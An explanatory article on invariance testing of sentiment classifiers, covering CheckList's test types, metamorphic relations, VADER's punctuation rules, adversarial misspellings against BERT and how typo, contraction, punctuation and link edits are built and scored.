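# Invariance testing of sentiment classifiers with typos, contractions, punctuation, handles and URLs

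## What an invariance test checks

A sentiment classifier is a model that labels a text, such as a review or a tweet, as positive, negative or neutral according to its writer's attitude. It usually also gives a probability for each possible label. An invariance test changes a surface detail of the text that should not affect the label, such as the order of two letters or the presence of a web link, and checks that the label stays the same. The term comes from CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented in *Beyond Accuracy*. The underlying idea is older and comes from software engineering, where testers often work with programs whose correct output nobody knows.

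A classifier's label depends on a chosen cut-off. The classifiers Ribeiro and colleagues tested included BERT and RoBERTa, two general language models fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled sentiment data from SST-2. SST-2 is the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Because SST-2 has no neutral label, the team treated any probability of positive sentiment between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral. Under that rule, a text at 0.68 is positive and a text at 0.65 is neutral. Near the cut-off, a tiny change in probability can therefore cause a flip, meaning that the original text and its edited version get different labels.

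### Why accuracy is not enough

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out data, meaning labelled texts that were set aside before training. These texts come from the same source as the training texts. If some quirk of spelling or punctuation goes together with positive reviews in the training texts, it will probably do so in the held-out texts too, and a model that relies on the quirk will score well. Ribeiro and colleagues gave this as one reason why held-out accuracy can overstate how well a model will do in use.

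Punctuation can carry a fair amount of predictive weight. For *Thumbs up?*, a paper of 2002 on film reviews, the researchers drew up a list of seven positive and seven negative cues, punctuation among them, after a quick look at word counts. The list sorted 69% of 1,400 reviews correctly, where guessing would have managed 50%. (They had looked at the test reviews too, so the figure is somewhat flattering.)

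A model can also come to depend on a very rare cue. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes an experiment in which actors' names were planted in film reviews so that each name went with one sentiment. When such a name appeared in just 1% of the training data, the model misclassified every test review that paired the name with the opposite sentiment. A held-out set drawn from the same pool would not have revealed the error, because name and sentiment would have agreed there too. A model could come to depend on a rare typo in the same way.

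Spelling also matters because a classifier may rely on single sentiment words. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of the shortcuts that text classifiers use, expresses the main features for SST-2 as word checks. One checks whether the text contains "great", "excellent", "fine", "admirable" or "promisingly". The features cluster around single sentiment words, and SST-2 sentences are short, averaging 19 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 231 for reviews in IMDB, another film-review collection. If "great" is the only such word in a sentence, misspelling it as "graet" may remove most of the information the classifier used, an effect that accuracy on correctly spelt sentences does not measure.

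Even a classifier's accuracy on sentences with a negation can overstate how well it handles negation. The 2020 BERT classifier correctly classified 91.5% of the SST-2 validation sentences with a negation, but it failed on 84.8% of the simple sentences that Ribeiro and colleagues wrote like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

### Testing without the right answer

One remedy would be to label many more texts, including misspelt ones. Software engineers call whatever determines whether an output is correct a "test oracle", and for a tweet the oracle is normally a person who reads it. The lack of a known correct answer for a new input is called the oracle problem. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that confidence in software built on large language models may require millions of test inputs, far more than anyone can afford to label. Teams that build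 on a ready-made model often have no labelled data at all, because they didn't need any for training.

Metamorphic testing avoids this problem. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the method in a technical report, *Metamorphic Testing*. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. In a large network, nobody can easily check that the route from *x* to *y* is the shortest. But if every link runs in both directions, the shortest distance from *y* to *x* must be the same. The tester swaps the two ends, runs the program again and compares the distances. If they differ, the program has an error, even though the true distance remains unknown.

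The sine function gives an even simpler case. Suppose a program returns 0.4695 for the sine of 28°. Chen, Poon and colleagues (2021), in *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks*, note that such an output is hard to check directly, because people know exact sine values only for special angles such as 90°. They compare it with the output for 388°, since the sine repeats every 360°. The reflection rule works equally well:

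sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*)

An angle x and 180° − x have the same sine, so if a program returns 0.4695 for the sine of 28° and 0.4712 for the sine of 152°, at least one output is wrong. This rule is an example of a metamorphic relation, a rule for how a program's outputs should relate when its inputs change in a known way.

For text, a tweet takes the place of the angle and an edit takes the place of the reflection. The classifier should give "Thanks for the quick rebooking" and "Thnaks for the quick rebooking" the same label, and the tester doesn't have to specify that label in advance. Unlike the reflection rule, which is a theorem, the claim that an edit leaves the sentiment unchanged is an assumption about language, and it is sometimes false.

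Not every small edit is expected to leave the output unchanged. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers, 32 of them for sentiment analysis. It lists "equivalence" as the expected outcome of swapping characters or substituting contractions, and "stronger" as the expected outcome of replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark.

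### The definition and a worked case

Let *f* be the classifier, *x* a text, and *T* a perturbation, that is, a rule that edits texts. The invariance test expects

*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

The edited text *T*(*x*) is a variant of *x*, and an original and its variants make up one test case. If *T* produces several variants, the expectation must hold for each. This expectation is a special case of the general form that Cho and colleagues use, "if the input relation holds, the output relation must hold". Here the input relation is that one text is an edited version of the other, and the output relation is that their labels are equal.

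A perturbation does not always have something to act on. A rule that turns "don't" into "do not" has no work to do in a sentence without contractions. *Datamorphic Testing* (2019) has a name for the requirement that inputs must meet before a relation says anything about them: the applicability condition. Cases that do not meet it drop out of the count, which gives

failure rate = failed test cases / applicable test cases

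Take five invented tweets to an airline and a perturbation that swaps two neighbouring letters.

| Tweet | Edit | Correct label | Label before edit | Label after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great crew on the Denver flight. | Great → Graet | positive | positive | neutral |
| You've lost my bag again. | lost → lsot | negative | negative | negative |
| What's the gate for flight 212? | gate → gaet | neutral | neutral | neutral |
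| Thanks for the quick rebooking. | Thanks → Thnaks | positive | positive | positive |
| Two hours late, what a lovely start. | lovely → lovley | negative | positive | positive |

All five tweets contain letters to swap, so all five cases are applicable. The label flips on one of them, the tweet about the crew, so the failure rate is 1/5, or 20%. If the perturbation had expanded contractions instead, only the two tweets with "You've" and "What's" would have been applicable, and a single flip would have meant a failure rate of 1/2, or 50%.

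The invariance test does not use the column of correct labels, which is included only for comparison. The classifier labels four of the five original tweets correctly and gets the sarcastic tweet about the delay wrong. That tweet passes the invariance test because the classifier gives the same wrong label to both versions. The only tweet that fails is the one about the crew, whose original the classifier labelled correctly, so accuracy on the originals and the failure rate reveal different errors.

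Some testers also set a tolerance and ignore changes in probability that fall within it. CheckList's sentiment tests count a failure only if the label changes and the probability shifts by more than 0.1, so a text whose probability falls from 0.68 to 0.65 passes even though its label has changed.

### Invariance beside the other two test types

All three types of CheckList test treat the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues could therefore run the same tests on their own fine-tuned classifiers and on commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

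A minimum functionality test is a small set of simple texts that checks one skill. The tester writes the texts and so knows the correct label for each. To test negation, for example, the researchers filled in a template to produce sentences such as "I didn't love the food", which a classifier should label negative. The test resembles an ordinary labelled test set but is smaller and narrower.

The invariance test starts from existing texts and needs no labels. In one of CheckList's examples, a typo changes "no thanks" to "no thakns" in a tweet to Southwest Airlines, and the prediction should not change.

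In a directional expectation test, the edit should affect the output in a known way. Ribeiro and colleagues added "You are lame." to the end of tweets addressed to airlines and required that the sentiment not become more positive, again with an allowance of 0.1. Like an invariance test, a directional test compares two outputs, so it also works on unlabelled text. In Cho and colleagues' catalogue, an exclamation mark should strengthen the sentiment, so it calls for a directional test.

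### What a pass leaves open

If the edit preserves the meaning, *x* and *T*(*x*) have the same correct label. A classifier that gives them different labels must therefore be wrong about at least one. Invariance is necessary for correctness but not sufficient, since two equal outputs may both be wrong. Likewise, a sine program that returned twice the sine of every angle would still satisfy the reflection rule.

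For sentiment, the extreme case is a classifier that labels every text "positive". *f*(*T*(*x*)) and *f*(*x*) are then both "positive" whatever *T* does to the text, so the failure rate is zero for typos, contractions, links and any other edit. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative texts, its accuracy is 50%. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) made this argument about image classifiers in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. They called such a model "trivially perturbation-robust" and proposed considering accuracy, sensitivity and invariance together.

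They also described the opposite failure, in which the true label changes but the model's output does not. For example, a classifier might give the same label to "I enjoyed the flight" and "I never enjoyed the flight". In their experiments on handwritten digits, models trained to withstand small pixel changes made this kind of error more often than models without that training. So training a model to be too invariant can cause errors, at least for images.

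A constant classifier passes every invariance test, so adding more of them does not help detect it. *GenMorph* (2023), a paper on generating metamorphic relations automatically, recommends using several relations with different input conditions because a single one is unlikely to catch every fault. That advice is sound for ordinary errors. A constant classifier also passes the directional test with "You are lame.", because its score never rises. Detecting it requires either labelled texts, as in an accuracy figure or a minimum functionality test, or a directional test that requires the output to change. Cho and colleagues list one such test for sentiment, in which adding a negation should change the output.

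Nearly constant classifiers do occur in practice. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 language models, all from 2024 or earlier, multiple-choice questions in the original wording and in five paraphrases. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models consistency and accuracy rose together (0.79). The six lowest-ranked models had an average accuracy of 0.24 on questions with four options, and their scores on each benchmark were almost identical, roughly as expected if each had picked the same option number nearly every time.

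More capable models can also be consistently wrong, though less crudely. Cho and colleagues ran their relations on SST-2 with GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all released before 2025, and compared the outcomes with the human labels. In 13% of the sentiment cases, the relation held although the model had mislabelled the original text. In another 5%, the original label was wrong and the relation failed, so the metamorphic tests missed about seven in ten of the mislabelled originals. In 22% of the cases, the relation failed although the original label was right, and checking only the original texts would have passed all of these. The figures cover directional relations as well as invariance, and some of the reported failures were false alarms.

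Newer models still appear to give consistent wrong answers. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) put financial questions to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, varied the questions in up to ten ways, and scored the agreement among the answers from 0 to 1. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had an agreement score of at least 0.8, and in 77.7% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. The two models shared about three and a half times as many of these consistent errors as chance would predict, so comparing their answers would not have been a safe substitute for labels either. The rates may well differ for sentiment, which is an easier task with fewer possible answers.

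Consistency was still informative in that study, where the odds of an error were about eight times higher among inconsistent answers than among consistent ones. But it could not be used to estimate how many errors remained among the consistent answers, so Zhang and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample before relying on agreement in a new domain. The same precaution suits a sentiment classifier with a low failure rate, since a few hundred labelled tweets would show whether its consistent answers are also correct.

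## Before 2020: spelling and punctuation as signal and as noise

Before CheckList, some researchers who built sentiment classifiers for social media treated exclamation marks, capitals and slang spellings as signs of what the writer felt. Others, who studied how well language software handles messy input, treated misspellings as noise that a good model should ignore. Invariance tests also assume that such variations are noise, so they give misleading results when spelling or punctuation does convey sentiment.

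### Emphasis in VADER

VADER (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) is a rule-based sentiment classifier for tweets and similar short texts. It relies on a lexicon of just over 7,500 words, abbreviations and emoticons instead of training on labelled texts. Each entry's score is the average of ten people's ratings on a scale from −4 to +4. "Good" scores 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Some deliberate misspellings have their own entries, such as "sux", which scores −1.5, the same as "sucks".

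To find out what else affects the strength of a sentiment, two experts read 800 strongly positive or negative tweets and noted recurring patterns. This led to five rules, two of them about surface form. An exclamation mark makes a positive text more positive and a negative text more negative. Writing a sentiment word in capitals has the same effect, provided that some other words in the text are not in capitals. The other three rules cover negation, the word "but", and degree words such as "extremely".

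Hutto and Gilbert used human ratings to set the size of each effect. They wrote six to ten versions of each of 30 tweets, for example changing "Yay. Another good phone interview." to "Yay! Another good phone interview!" They mixed these 200 tweets with 800 others and asked 30 people to rate the intensity of all 1,000. Replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark raised the average rating by 0.291 points. A second exclamation mark added 0.215 and a third 0.208. Capitals added 0.733, compared with 0.293 for a word like "extremely".

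The experiment has the same form as an invariance test, but with people instead of a model, and their ratings were not invariant. The increments are rough averages because they come from only 30 tweets, which the researchers rewrote themselves. Later studies also found that punctuation can change the sentiment readers perceive.

### One sentence through the rules

NLTK, a Python library for language processing, includes a version of VADER whose arithmetic is easy to follow in Hutto, Klein and colleagues' *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*. The program looks up each word, adds the scores and any emphasis into a sum *s*, and converts the sum to a number between −1 and 1:

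score = *s* / √(*s*² + 15)

In "The book was good." only "good" has an entry, so *s* is 1.9 and the score is 1.9 / √18.61 = 0.4404. That matches the output printed in vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example*. The code adds 0.292 for each exclamation mark, up to four, and 0.733 for capitals. Hutto and Gilbert counted scores between −0.05 and 0.05 as neutral, which gives these results:

| Sentence | Sum *s* | Score | Label |
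|---|---|---|---|
| The book was good. | 1.9 | 0.440 | positive |
| The book was good! | 1.9 + 0.292 = 2.192 | 0.493 | positive |
| The book was GOOD. | 1.9 + 0.733 = 2.633 | 0.562 | positive |
| The book was GOOD!!! | 1.9 + 0.733 + 0.876 = 3.509 | 0.671 | positive |
| The book was godo. | 0 | 0 | neutral |
| The book was godo! | 0 | 0 | neutral |

Emphasis changes VADER's score but rarely its label. An exclamation mark can't turn a positive text negative, and it can change a neutral label only if the text was already close to the cut-off. VADER would therefore pass most invariance tests that add an exclamation mark and compare labels, even though its exclamation-mark rule is meant to change the score.

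The typo does more damage. "Godo" has no entry and counts as zero, which leaves the exclamation mark with nothing to amplify.

The code also has a quirk that an invariance test would catch. It strips at most three exclamation marks from the end of a word before looking it up. "The book was good!!!" scores as intended, but "good!!!!" matches no entry, so the score drops to zero and the label changes to neutral. Handles can have a smaller effect. A tweet written entirely in capitals gets no bonus for them, because no word stands out, but adding a lowercase handle makes the capitals count as emphasis and raises the score.

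VADER did well for such a simple program. On 4,200 tweets, its scores correlated at 0.881 with the average of 20 human raters, compared with 0.888 for a single rater. It is harder to tell how much the rules contributed. When Hutto and Gilbert added all five rules to the competing methods, those methods' correlations rose by a modest 5.2% on average, and part of that gain must come from the rules for negation and "but" rather than those for punctuation and capitals.

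### Misspellings in machine translation

Some of the best-known early evidence for treating misspellings as noise came from machine translation. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) gave misspelt transcripts of TED talks in French, German and Czech to three systems that translate into English. Char2char processed text character by character. Nematus used subword tokens (words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary). CharCNN kept words as units but computed each word's vector (the list of numbers that represents it) from its characters.

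The researchers produced some errors by rule. They swapped two neighbouring inner letters ("noise" to "nosie"), scrambled all the inner letters ("nisoe"), scrambled the whole word ("iones"), or replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("noide"). For natural errors, they collected misspellings from Wikipedia's edit histories and from essays by language learners, then replaced every word for which they had one.

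They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. The results for German were as follows:

| System | Correct spelling | Letter swaps | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 10.68 |

These losses are steep, but the test texts contained many errors. Every word of four or more letters had a swap, whereas natural errors replaced only about 40% of the words in the German texts. The table therefore doesn't show that a natural error does less harm than a swap. The figures also don't carry over to sentiment, because a sentiment label may depend on one word, while a translation has to render every word. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (2021) later reported that sensitivity to noise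 varies greatly by task.

A more useful result for invariance testing is that training on swapped letters did not help charCNN with natural errors. After training on German texts full of letter swaps, it translated swapped text almost perfectly by its own standard (34.76), but it scored 13.37 on natural errors, slightly worse than without the extra training. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the natural German errors to see why. Around a third were phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third left out characters. Swapped letters were among the less common kinds.

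*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) found that training on a mixture of artificial errors recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU points lost to natural errors. Artificial and natural misspellings evidently have something in common, but a tester who only swaps letters doesn't learn much about how a model will handle words that people spell by sound.

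Belinkov and Bisk also built a translation system that represented each word by the average of its characters' vectors. Swapping letters doesn't change the average, so the system would pass any letter-swap test. But ignoring letter order also loses information that a translator needs, and the system scored 27.53 on correctly spelt German, about seven points below charCNN.

### The WildNLP corruptions

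In *Models in the Wild* (2019), Rychalska and colleagues introduced WildNLP, a toolkit for testing models on corrupted text. They applied it to question answering, natural language inference, named entity recognition and sentiment analysis. They concluded that high performance on a task does not ensure robustness, although newer word representations that take the surrounding words into account improved it.

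The documentation of WildNLP describes eight corruptions, which users can combine:

| Corruption | What it does | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | removes "a", "an" or "the", or puts in the wrong one | probability of 0.5 |
| Character removal | deletes characters from words | half the words, at least one character in each |
| Swap | swaps two characters within a word | up to every word |
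| Digits to words | writes numbers out | every number |
| Misspelling | uses Wikipedia's list of common misspellings | every word on the list |
| Punctuation | adds or removes a chosen mark | removes every comma |
| Keyboard | replaces a character with a neighbouring key | 1% of words, at least one |
| Sentiment masking | hides one character of an opinion word behind an asterisk | every negative word on a published list |

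Several of these resemble the perturbations in later invariance tests, but their default settings differ greatly in strength. In a ten-word sentence, the keyboard rule edits one word, while the swap rule may edit all ten. If a classifier fails more often on swaps, the larger number of edits may be the reason, so a fair comparison has to use the same number of edits for both rules.

The swap rule can also leave a word unchanged. Swapping the two *t*s in "letter", for example, gives "letter" again. Such a variant can never cause a flip, so a tester should leave it out of the count.

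Sentiment masking is unusual because it targets the words that carry the sentiment. It imitates people who disguise insults to get past a forum's moderation. A reader will usually still recognise a negative word with one letter missing, but VADER, for example, would have no entry for it.

### One chosen typo in a film review

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) studied how much a single deliberately chosen misspelling can harm a sentiment classifier. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and allowed four kinds of edit: swapping two neighbouring letters, dropping a letter, adding a letter, or replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key. They left each word's first and last letters unchanged, because readers cope well with changes in between, and did not edit words of fewer than four letters or very common words such as "the".

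For each sentence, a program tried the permitted edits until one changed BERT's prediction. One edit per sentence lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, slightly worse than guessing, and two edits lowered it to 24.6%. Swaps alone lowered accuracy to 64.1%, and added letters alone lowered it to 46.2%. BERT correctly labelled the sentence "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" as positive, but changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" made the prediction negative.

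Pruthi and colleagues also checked whether the edits preserved meaning. Human judges found that 48 of 50 edited reviews that the model had misclassified still expressed the original sentiment, as did 49 of 50 unedited reviews. The sample is small, but it suggests that few of the flips were due to a real change of sentiment.

### From letters to tokens

BERT is vulnerable partly because of the way it reads text. Its tokenizer, the component that splits a text into subword tokens, has a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have a token of their own, and rarer strings have to be put together from fragments. Suppose that a small, invented vocabulary contains "great", "gr", "ae" and "t", and that the tokenizer always takes the longest piece that fits:

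| Spelling | Tokens |
|---|---|
| great | great |
| graet | gr + ae + t |

The model has learned a vector for each token from the texts in which that token appeared. The vector for "great" reflects many sentences of praise. The fragment "gr" may have come from many pleasant and unpleasant words, so its vector carries little information about sentiment by itself. A typo that a reader sees as two swapped letters gives the model three different tokens instead of one, and its later layers have to infer the intended word from the fragments and the context.

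The way a word is split into tokens can affect a model even when the spelling is correct. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) fed the language model OLMo-2 the same text split in different ways, for example "probable" as one token or as "prob" and "able", and found that the split changed the model's internal vectors. The difference shrank considerably during training but did not disappear, so newer models partly learn that different fragments can spell the same word. The average shift caused by typos settled during training in the layers examined, except the last, where it grew. These measurements used programming tasks and show changes inside the model, not how often it mislabels sentiment.

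A model that reads characters avoids the splitting problem. "Graet" still contains the same five characters as "great", with two in a different order. Byte-level models do much the same with bytes, the units in which computers store text, and an ordinary English letter takes up one byte. One might expect such models to cope better with typos. Pruthi and colleagues compared BERT with three smaller networks that read words, characters or both, and found otherwise:

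| What the classifier reads | Accuracy without edits | After one chosen edit | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Subword tokens (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

BERT was the most accurate model on correctly spelled text, but after one chosen edit the plain word model was almost 13 points more accurate. A word model replaces every word outside its vocabulary with the same "unknown" marker, so it receives the same input for "beuatiful" as for "beautful". The exception is a typo that produces another known word. For a character or subword model, each misspelling is a new input and therefore another chance to find one that causes an error.

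The comparison is imperfect because BERT had far more training than the other networks, and the character model was the weakest even without edits. Belinkov and Bisk's results also suggest the opposite for errors that weren't chosen to fool the model. In German, keyboard typos left charCNN with 18% of its original BLEU score and char2char with 10%, but Nematus, the subword system, with only 2%. Reading characters may well help with ordinary typos but offer little protection against an attacker who can search through every possible typo.

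### A word recogniser in front of the classifier

Pruthi and colleagues placed a second model, a word recogniser, in front of BERT to repair the text before classification. For each word, the recogniser receives the first letter, the last letter, and a count of each letter in between, regardless of order. It uses this and the surrounding words to predict the intended word. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" produce the same input, so swapping inner letters has no effect.

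The team tried three ways of handling words that the recogniser could not identify: passing them on unchanged, using a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or replacing them with a neutral word such as "a".

| Setup | Accuracy without edits | After one chosen edit | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Second recogniser | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
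| Unknown words made neutral | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

After one edit, the neutral replacement restored accuracy to 75.0%, recovering about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the attack, but it lowered accuracy on unedited text by two points. When the attack used only swaps, accuracy stayed at 88.3%. Further training on misspelt examples, tested for comparison, reached only 47.0% after one edit of any kind. Other ways to harden a model came later.

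The setup with the second recogniser was the most accurate, getting 6.9% of words wrong against 10.6% for the neutral replacement, yet it was slightly less robust. Pruthi and colleagues explained this by measuring sensitivity, the number of different outputs a recogniser produces for all the misspellings of a word. Turning every unrecognised word into "a" leaves an attacker few distinct inputs to try, much as the "unknown" marker does in a word model.

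Neutral replacement can also delete information. In a second task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, it lowered BERT's accuracy on unedited text from 89% to 84% because the recogniser altered some correctly spelt names. A sentiment classifier could lose a rare but informative adjective in the same way.

### Average harm and worst-case harm

The fall from 90.3% to 45.8% is easy to misread as the effect of typos in general. It is the effect of the most harmful typo that a program could find in each sentence. Random edits answer a different question, namely how often an ordinary mistake will mislead the classifier. With *A*(*s*) for the set of all permitted variants of a text *s*, the two quantities are

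average-case accuracy = mean over *s* of the share of variants in *A*(*s*) that the model labels correctly

worst-case accuracy = mean over *s* of 1 if the model labels every variant in *A*(*s*) correctly, and 0 otherwise

The sentence about the "triumph" shows how much average-case and worst-case accuracy can differ. Under Pruthi and colleagues' rules, its five longer words allow 27 swaps. Suppose only the swap that produces "beuatiful" caused a wrong label. A random swap would then cause an error one time in 27, so average-case accuracy on this sentence would be about 96%. Worst-case accuracy would be zero, because a search would always find the one bad swap.

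*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) avoided trying every edit by using a character-level classifier's internal calculations to estimate which changes would hurt its performance most. A few such changes were enough to lower its accuracy greatly. This method requires access to the model's internals. *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* (2020) compared random edits with targeted ones, using LIME, a method for estimating how much each word contributes to a prediction.

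Whether the average or the worst case matters more depends on whether the errors are accidental or deliberate. An airline that sorts its customers' tweets mostly receives accidental typos, so the average is the better guide, ideally measured with errors drawn from real tweets. A forum whose users disguise insults has to consider the worst case, which can be poor even when the average is good. A poor worst case does not mean that ordinary typos are a serious problem.

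Invariance tests can fall anywhere between the two, depending on how many variants they use, because one changed prediction fails the whole test case. With the same classifier, the "triumph" sentence would fail about 4% of the time with one random swap, 37% of the time with ten different swaps, and every time with all 27. Two failure rates for typos are therefore comparable only if both tests used the same number of variants per text.

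## 2020: how CheckList builds and scores its tests

Before CheckList, teams that studied noisy text mostly wrote their own edits and counted errors in their own way. CheckList combined tests of noisy text with tests of negation, names and other features of language. It consists of a method for deciding what to test and a Python package for building, running and scoring the tests.

### The matrix

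The method starts from a table whose rows are capabilities a language model needs and whose columns are the three test types. The tester tries to think of at least one test for each cell. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten capabilities: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms and antonyms), robustness, named entities, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (whom "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic.

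Three of the rows look like this for sentiment, with examples from the tests published in the paper:

| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "That cabin crew is extraordinary." is positive | Replace "the" with "our" | Add "You are brilliant."; the score must not fall |
| Robustness | none | Swap two neighbouring characters | none |
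| Negation | "The food is not poor." is positive or neutral | none | none |

Empty cells are normal. Adding a negation usually changes the sentiment, for example, so negation is a poor fit for an invariance test.

The robustness row covers typos and irrelevant changes. Invariance tests also appear in other rows. For example, replacing "San Jose" with "Denver" belongs to named entities. Both kinds of edit should leave the prediction unchanged, but a model whose predictions change with city names has a different fault from one whose predictions change with misspellings, and developers will probably need a different fix.

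Typos are among the things testers think of without help. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. The six who received no guidance covered an average of 3.2 capabilities, mainly robustness, vocabulary and taxonomy. The six who received the list of capabilities covered 7.5 and found 5.5 bugs they rated worth fixing, compared with 2.2 in the first group. All participants wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the study supports the list of capabilities but doesn't show how well people design perturbations. For typos, the matrix's main benefit may be keeping them from taking up the whole test plan.

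### Airline tweets as source texts

For a minimum functionality test, the tester can fill in a template. For example, the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." produces 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 sentences from three negations, four verbs and five things. For the robustness tests, Ribeiro and colleagues instead edited existing texts, which were unlabelled tweets addressed to airlines. They chose tweets because the commercial services they tested listed social media as a use.

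This choice affects what a failure means. The team had fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on film reviews, so even unedited tweets differed from the text these two models were tuned on. Tweets also often contain handles, links and odd spellings before any edit. One published typo case adds a typo to a tweet that already includes "I cri".

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *CheckList*, their public code repository, supply the test texts in a file named `tests_n500`. The published failure rates for typos and for links are all multiples of 0.2 percentage points, as they would be with 500 cases per test. The rates for changed personal names don't follow this pattern, probably because fewer tweets contained a name. With 500 cases, a failure rate of 10% has a standard error of

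√(0.1 × 0.9 / 500) ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3 percentage points. A repeat with fresh tweets could easily give 8% or 12%. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this suggests, because all the models received the same tweets, but a gap of 0.2 points still amounts to a single tweet.

### The five edits

The sentiment suite has five robustness tests, all of them invariance tests. Here are the edits applied to two of the invented tweets from earlier:

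| Test | Original | Possible variant | No variant if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random links and handles | Great crew on the Denver flight. | Great crew on the Denver flight. @k3VtQz | (always applies) |
| Punctuation | Great crew on the Denver flight. | Great crew on the Denver flight | the rule finds nothing to add or remove |
| One typo | Great crew on the Denver flight. | Graet crew on the Denver flight. | the text has fewer than two characters |
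| Two typos | Great crew on the Denver flight. | Graet crwe on the Denver flight. | the text has fewer than two characters |
| Contractions | You've lost my bag again. | You have lost my bag again. | the text has nothing to contract or expand |

A short description such as "one typo" leaves out several details that anyone writing a new version of these tests has to decide, and some of those choices change the failure rate.

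**Links and handles.** In the paper's two examples, "@pi9QDK" and "https://t.co/PWK1jb", the addition comes at the end of the tweet and contains six random characters. Ribeiro and colleagues stress that they chose the strings at random and did not search for harmful ones. Randomness also keeps the addition free of meaning. A handle such as "@WorstAirlineEver" would express an opinion, and so could a hashtag. When Microsoft's sentiment analysis team applied CheckList to its own model, it tested whether the model understood "#IHateYou".

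**Punctuation.** AllenNLP, a software library for language processing, has its own CheckList-style tests. A function in its *utils* applies the simplest rule: it removes all punctuation from a text that has any, and otherwise adds a full stop. Each text therefore gets exactly one variant.

Removing all punctuation from a tweet can change too much. If the rule counts apostrophes and @ signs as punctuation, "@united don't bother :)" becomes "united dont bother", which loses the handle and the emoticon and misspells "don't". A narrower rule edits only the end of the text. It gives "Great crew!" two variants, "Great crew" and "Great crew.", but gives "Great crew." only one, "Great crew". The number of variants therefore differs from text to text, which matters for scoring.

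CheckList adds one typo by swapping a character with its neighbour. The swap can occur in a handle as well as an ordinary word. In one published example, "@JetBlue" becomes "@JeBtlue". The swap can also move a word's first letter, which Pruthi and colleagues' experiments left in place. A question-answering test, for example, turns "duty" into "udty".

**Two typos.** This test makes two swaps in the same variant, so the model receives both errors together. If the swaps overlap, one letter may move two places ("Great" to "Geart"), and if both fall on the same pair, the second undoes the first.

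A contraction test can expand "What's" to "What is" or contract "What is" to "What's". TextAttack, a library for attacking language models, has separate operations for contracting and expanding. A tweet such as "I'm late and it is your fault" allows both edits, so it can have two variants.

Expanding contractions is hard because "'s" may stand for "is" or "has" or mark a possessive. A simple rule could turn "What's happened to my bag?" into "What is happened to my bag?" A reader would still recognise the complaint, but the grammatical error means the test no longer measures only the effect of expanding the contraction.

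TextAttack includes a ready-made attack called CheckList2020, which is easy to confuse with CheckList's own tests. The attack changes contractions, locations, personal names and numbers, but doesn't add typos or links. Because it searches for an edit that makes the classifier wrong, its results are closer to worst-case accuracy than to a CheckList failure rate.

### Swaps that move a space or change nothing

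The description "swap one character with its neighbor" allows swaps with a space and swaps of two identical letters. CheckList's typo function receives the whole text, so it could swap a letter with a space unless it prevents this. TextFlint, another testing library, takes one word at a time, so it can't move a space, but it doesn't check for identical letters.

"Great crew on the Denver flight." shows how much this choice matters. The tweet has 32 characters and thus 31 neighbouring pairs:

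| Kind of pair | Number | Example of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Two letters in the same word | 20 | Graet crew |
| A letter and a space | 10 | Grea tcrew |
| A letter and the full stop | 1 | fligh.t |

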